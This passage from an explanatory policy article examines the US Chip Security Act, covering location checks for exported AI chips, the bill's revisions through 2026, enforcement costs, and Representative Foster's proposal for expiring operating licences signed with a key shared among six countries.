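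Taken alone, this is weak evidence. Foster, a sponsor of the bill, was recalling a private conversation and didn't name the people he spoke to. It is also unclear what "this" covered. An engineer could truthfully say that Nvidia can estimate which country a cooperative customer's Blackwell chips are in without believing that it can catch a smuggler with a rack of H100s. Nvidia's silence doesn't settle the matter, because companies often decline to comment on private meetings.

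The remark is still believable, because Nvidia had shown its location software to others a year earlier. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The case that Nvidia could build a basic check is strong without Foster's account, which is more useful as a sign that Nvidia's engineers may not share the doubts of the company's trade association.

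Foster said he did not ask why Nvidia hadn't adopted tracking voluntarily if it was so easy. In October, the magazine had asked Nvidia a related question, whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling. Nvidia didn't answer directly, replying that the diversion found so far was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. That reply disputes the need for tracking rather than its feasibility, and it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's central estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power.

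### The fear of backdoors

Industry critics also raise objections that would apply even if the check worked perfectly. They say that any feature the government forces into a chip gives hackers another point of attack, and that foreign customers will stop trusting American hardware. Neuffer warned that hurrying "complex, costly, and unproven security features" into law could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but objects that a mandate would give the impression that Washington was extending its control over American AI technology.

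In summer 2025, after American politicians began calling for location verification, China's top cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its products contained backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* notes that Beijing had the same suspicion about the software Nvidia revealed that December.

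Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could build location verification without weakening the security of its chips. This is possible because the timing check needs no remote access. The landmark server only asks the chip to sign a random number and times the answer. It doesn't log in or read the customer's data. If the firmware accepts no other request, an attacker who took over the server could not use it to reach the customer's work. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the attacker could falsify the timings, which would corrupt the authorities' records without exposing the customer's data.

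This answers the charge that a location check is inherently a backdoor, but code that handles messages from outside can still have bugs, and a bug in the most protected part of a GPU would be serious. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that the draft bill would make the commerce secretary responsible for ensuring that the mechanisms introduce no exploitable vulnerabilities. Independent testing and published code would give buyers more reason for confidence than an official's assurance. Nvidia has already made the Fleet Intelligence agent open source so that customers can inspect it.

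Nvidia already controls which firmware its GPUs will run, so a government that could secretly compel the company to sign harmful firmware would not need a location law to do it. A buyer who distrusts the American government therefore has more reason to worry about that control than about the location check. The mandate would make buyers' dependence on Nvidia more visible, which could reduce sales even if the technical risk were small. Buyers may also fear that tracking will lead to remote shutdown, although the check itself cannot shut down a chip.

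Nobody knows how many customers outside China would leave. Beijing's reaction is a poor guide, because the controls are aimed at China. Six companies disagreed with the chip lobby in a letter to congressional leaders, as reported in NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that better verification would bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. That is plausible for a data centre operator in Malaysia or the Gulf whose orders now attract suspicion, but both this forecast and Neuffer's warning come from interested parties.

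## What would happen when a check fails

Under the Chip Security Act, a failed location check could lead to a report to BIS and perhaps an inspection, but the chip would keep running wherever it was. Foster's operating licences are meant to prevent a smuggled chip from starting, but the bill now in Congress does not require them.

### What the bill first required

The *Chip Security Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025, would give the commerce secretary 180 days from enactment to require that every advanced AI chip have a location verification mechanism before a company exports it, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. The rule would not apply to chips already abroad unless someone moved them through legal channels.

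By the same deadline, licence holders would have to start promptly reporting to BIS any credible information they obtained that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The duty would cover only information they obtained, so a seller who never looked would have nothing to report. The text does not specify who would run the location checks or how often.

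In his May 2025 talk, Foster said the bill would make manufacturers and distributors keep a database of where all their GPUs are. The bill's text is weaker, since it provides only that the secretary "may" keep a record of each chip's location and user, and may require licence holders to supply the information.

The secretary would also have a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Operating licences would fit that description. Foster described this part as a study rather than a mandate, but within two years of completing it, the secretary would have to require any mechanism judged appropriate. The original bill could therefore have led to operating licences without another vote in Congress.

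### How the bill changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares its wording with the original.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main rule | 180 days | One year |
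| What the mechanism must show | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Audits or company attestations instead of a technical check | Not mentioned | Allowed, if the secretary accepts them |
| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about diversion or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Further mechanisms | Study due in one year; the secretary must require those judged appropriate | Study due in two years; the secretary may require them |

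If the committee version became law in December 2026, the main rule might not apply until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until about the end of 2030. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The changes began well before the Semiconductor Industry Association's public statement of March 2026. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives already allowed audits and company certifications, and an August amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had the one-year deadline. Industry may still have lobbied before those changes. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the bill with Foster, said it had benefited from "industry feedback" and the administration's technical help, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

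Foster said in May 2025 that the bill would mandate "the necessary circuitry" for chips to prove their location, but its text already allowed software or firmware instead. Under the committee version, a company might comply without any location check in the chip if the secretary accepted audits or attestations.

The new reporting rule is stricter, however. A chip that stopped responding would fail to confirm that it had not been diverted, so a company would have to report the failure after a reasonable time for repairs. Under the original wording, the company could have argued that a lack of response was not credible information.

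In June 2026 Huizenga offered similar text as an amendment to the House version of the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) weakens the reporting rule again, because the secretary's final regulations "may include" it, whereas the committee version used "includes". The secretary could also waive any of the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met. Attestations would have to come from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the secretary considers reliable. American companies and their subsidiaries would also have to certify that they keep continuous control of the chips. These terms would suit a large American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia, and such a company has much less reason to lie than a shell company.

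The June text also exempts chips inside the United States. A smuggler who bought chips supposedly for American use, as Hao Global did, could therefore get them without a location mechanism, unless manufacturers installed one in every chip they sold.

The defence bill is the act's most likely route into law, because Congress has passed one every year for over 50 years. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Senate version was set to include the act and two other bills on chip exports. The Chinese embassy objected to the "negative content about China". On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026)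 describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

As of 4 December, the final text had not appeared and neither chamber had voted on it. Faisal describes the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that companies will still have alternatives to a signal-delay check.

### From a failed check to an investigation

Tim Fist argues that location checks would show BIS where to look. Suppose a company has exported 100,000 chips and smugglers have taken 5,000 of them to China, where they all fail the check. If 2 percent of the other 95,000 also fail because of bad connections, BIS gets 6,900 failures, of which 72 percent are smuggled chips. Inspectors can ignore the 93,100 chips that passed for now.

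The share of failures that are false alarms depends heavily on how common smuggling is. With only 500 smuggled chips and the same error rate, there would be 2,490 failures, and four out of five would be false alarms. BIS could still learn a lot from the pattern of failures. Scattered failures in a busy data centre probably mean network trouble, but if all 2,400 chips in a new Malaysian facility stop responding in the same week, an inspector should visit.

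The inspector could find the chips and fix the connection, or find an empty room. If the room is empty, the chips are probably beyond recovery, but BIS would know which buyer and broker to investigate and could refuse them further licences. Under the June text, breaking the act's rules would count as a violation of the main US export control law, with the same penalties. Smugglers would need a new shell company more often and could lose orders they had not yet received.

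All of this requires staff, and BIS could end up with many more leads than it can follow. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention more inspectors abroad, and CNAS counted six officers for most of Asia.

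Audits without a technical check would make this worse, since inspectors would have to visit honest and dishonest buyers alike. Rehman also objects to the bill's call for "periodic" audits, and argues that they should be random or at very short notice so that owners can't prepare. Even on a surprise visit, inspectors would need to test the chips, given the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case.

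CSET prefers signal-delay checks backed by inspections, based on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It wants a central system for these "ping-based" checks, which it considers more robust than other ways of locating chips remotely, and than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail in chips. They would also cost less than physical inspections and scale better to large numbers of chips.

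CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The ten extra BIS employees would cost about $2.4 million a year. Adding IAPS's estimate for the landmark servers brings the total to roughly $5 million to $15 million. That is substantial compared with the bureau's $55 million enforcement budget, and it doesn't cover any additional inspections.

CSET is also more cautious than Foster about the benefits. It expects location checks to generate leads and impose costs on smugglers, but warns that their "significant shortcomings" limit their net value and have received too little attention. Because chips change hands, CSET recommends that a single body know where each one should be and report when it is elsewhere. It also recommends that an independent operator, certified by BIS, run the servers. If Nvidia ran them, it would be checking its own customers and could lose sales when a check failed.

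CSET recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first, so that the industry can test them before BIS decides whether to mandate one. The committee version's flexibility is therefore more than a concession to industry. But the trial period might never end, because the secretary would have no duty to require anything stronger later.

Nvidia has started to move beyond a purely voluntary system. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that its "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence. Under such a requirement, a customer not running the software would itself be a warning sign. But unless Nvidia also changes the software, a dishonest operator could run it and enter a false location.

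Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and delay measurements can't tell which. This is a reason to keep records of users as well as locations, which the bill permits but does not require. A failed check should still not be ignored, because a chip that has gone to China without a licence is contraband whoever uses it.

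### A chip that needs permission to start

An operating licence is a cryptographic permission that a chip would need in order to start. In Foster's plan, the GPU's built-in software would check for a valid licence at every start-up. The licence would need an expiry date and the issuer's digital signature. It would also have to name one particular chip, so that an owner couldn't use copies of a single licence on thousands of GPUs.

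The chip must check whether the licence has expired against a clock that its owner can't set back. Foster suggests either a trusted source of time on the internet or a protected timer inside the GPU module. He says Nvidia's modules already have such a timer, in a component called a Trusted Platform Module. With a built-in timer, the chip could work offline, and the owner would renew the licence about every six months.

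Expiring licences would fix the worst weakness of location checks, which is that a smuggler can disconnect the chip. A disconnected chip would keep working only until its licence ran out. The issuer could also refuse to renew a licence until the chip had passed a location check, although Foster presents licensing and location checks as independent mechanisms.

A chip that disappeared the day after a renewal would still work for almost six months. That would be long enough to train a model, but knowing that the chip would then stop working should greatly reduce what Chinese buyers would pay. A shorter licence would cut the time a smuggled chip keeps working, but cause more trouble for honest owners. If the chip checked its licence only when it started, a smuggler could keep using it after the licence expired by not restarting it. Foster mentions start-up as one example of when the check could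 happen, and a licensing system would probably need to repeat the check while the chip was running.

The start-up check is useless if the owner can skip it, so Foster wants mandatory secure boot, which means the chip runs only software with a valid signature. He also wants rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older version that has no licence check. Both are established techniques, and Nvidia's recent GPUs already require signed firmware.

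Foster said he had not "absolutely resolved" whether Nvidia's GPUs have a debug mode that bypasses secure boot. Nvidia's public documents, as he reads them, "sort of go both ways." Engineers use debug modes to find faults, but a smuggler could use one to start an unlicensed chip. Foster thinks firmware probably controls whether the bypass is possible, in which case Nvidia could block it with an update. If the hardware controls it, Nvidia could fix only new designs, and chips already sold would remain vulnerable.

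### Four keys out of six

Whoever holds the key that signs licences decides which chips may run. To share that power, Foster would divide the key among six of the countries that control the choke points of chip production, so that any four of them together could issue a licence.

Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method based on the fact that four points determine a cubic curve. The secret key is the number *k* in

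f(x) = k + ax + bx² + cx³

where *a*, *b* and *c* are random. The first country receives the value f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(6). Any four countries can combine their values to work out the curve and find *k*. Three countries learn nothing, because for every possible *k* there is a curve that fits their three values. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, but the principle is the same.

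Reassembling the key would briefly put all of it in one place, where someone could copy it. With threshold signatures, each country instead signs with its own share, and the four partial signatures combine into one valid signature without anyone holding the whole key.

With this arrangement, no country could issue or block licences alone, but any three members together could block all licences. The system would survive the loss of any two members, which matters to Foster because he worries that a member such as Taiwan might no longer have an independent government after a war.

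But the split covers only the licences. The US government could get around its partners by ordering Nvidia to sign firmware that ignored the shared key or accepted a different one. To share control in practice, the six countries would also need some say over firmware updates, or at least a way to inspect them.

Foster calls this shared control his "endgame". He hopes international conferences on AI safety would "mean something" if governments were negotiating the conditions for a licence to run GPUs. One condition might be that owners of large groups of chips regularly report how they are using them. In Foster's example, if Elon Musk stopped reporting, the licence issuers could raise the matter when his licence was next up for renewal.

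This goes well beyond smuggling. Musk's companies are American, so the example applies only if licences cover chips inside the United States, and the June text of the Chip Security Act expressly does not cover those chips. A government can support action against smugglers without accepting an international body's power over its own companies. Licences would give that body a means of enforcement, but its members would still have to agree on the conditions, and Foster says little in his talk about what those should be beyond reporting.

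### The off-switch objection

Nvidia's slogan on this subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The objection to kill switches is much stronger against operating licences than against location checks, because a licence is designed to stop the chip if it isn't renewed. Unlike a remote off switch, a licence wouldn't let anyone send a command to shut down a running chip at once. The issuers could only decline to renew it, and the owner would have up to six months' warning. That difference may not be very reassuring to a foreign buyer planning to use its chips for years.

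Licences would also add a new risk of accidental failure. If owners always renewed on the last day and expiry dates were spread evenly, a one-week failure of the licensing system would leave about 4 percent of chips without a valid licence. Early renewal and a grace period would prevent most of these lapses. A long political dispute among the issuers would be more serious, since every licence would run out within six months.

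Foster's answer is the divided key, which protects a buyer in Malaysia from a sudden decision in Washington. By design, it doesn't protect the buyer from a joint decision by the licensing countries. The alternative to giving those countries this power over honest owners is to leave smuggled chips usable indefinitely.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to distance it from this argument. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the clause it quotes, which means that nothing in the act directs the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause doesn't prohibit such a mechanism, and the June text leaves the secretary's other enforcement powers intact. But the supporters are right that the act itself would not impose operating licences.

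### Foster's next bill

Foster has wanted both location checks and operating licences from the start. The 2025 bill required only the location check, but he told his audience that May that licensing was "ultimately going to be important". The June 2026 text no longer lists changing the functionality of illegally acquired chips among the methods to study, so the act is now a much less obvious route to operating licences.

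In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs. Newsroom America reports that the system would verify the licence before a chip could "connect", whereas in his 2025 talk the chip would refuse to start. If a failed check only blocked outside connections, a smuggler could still use the GPUs on a private network.
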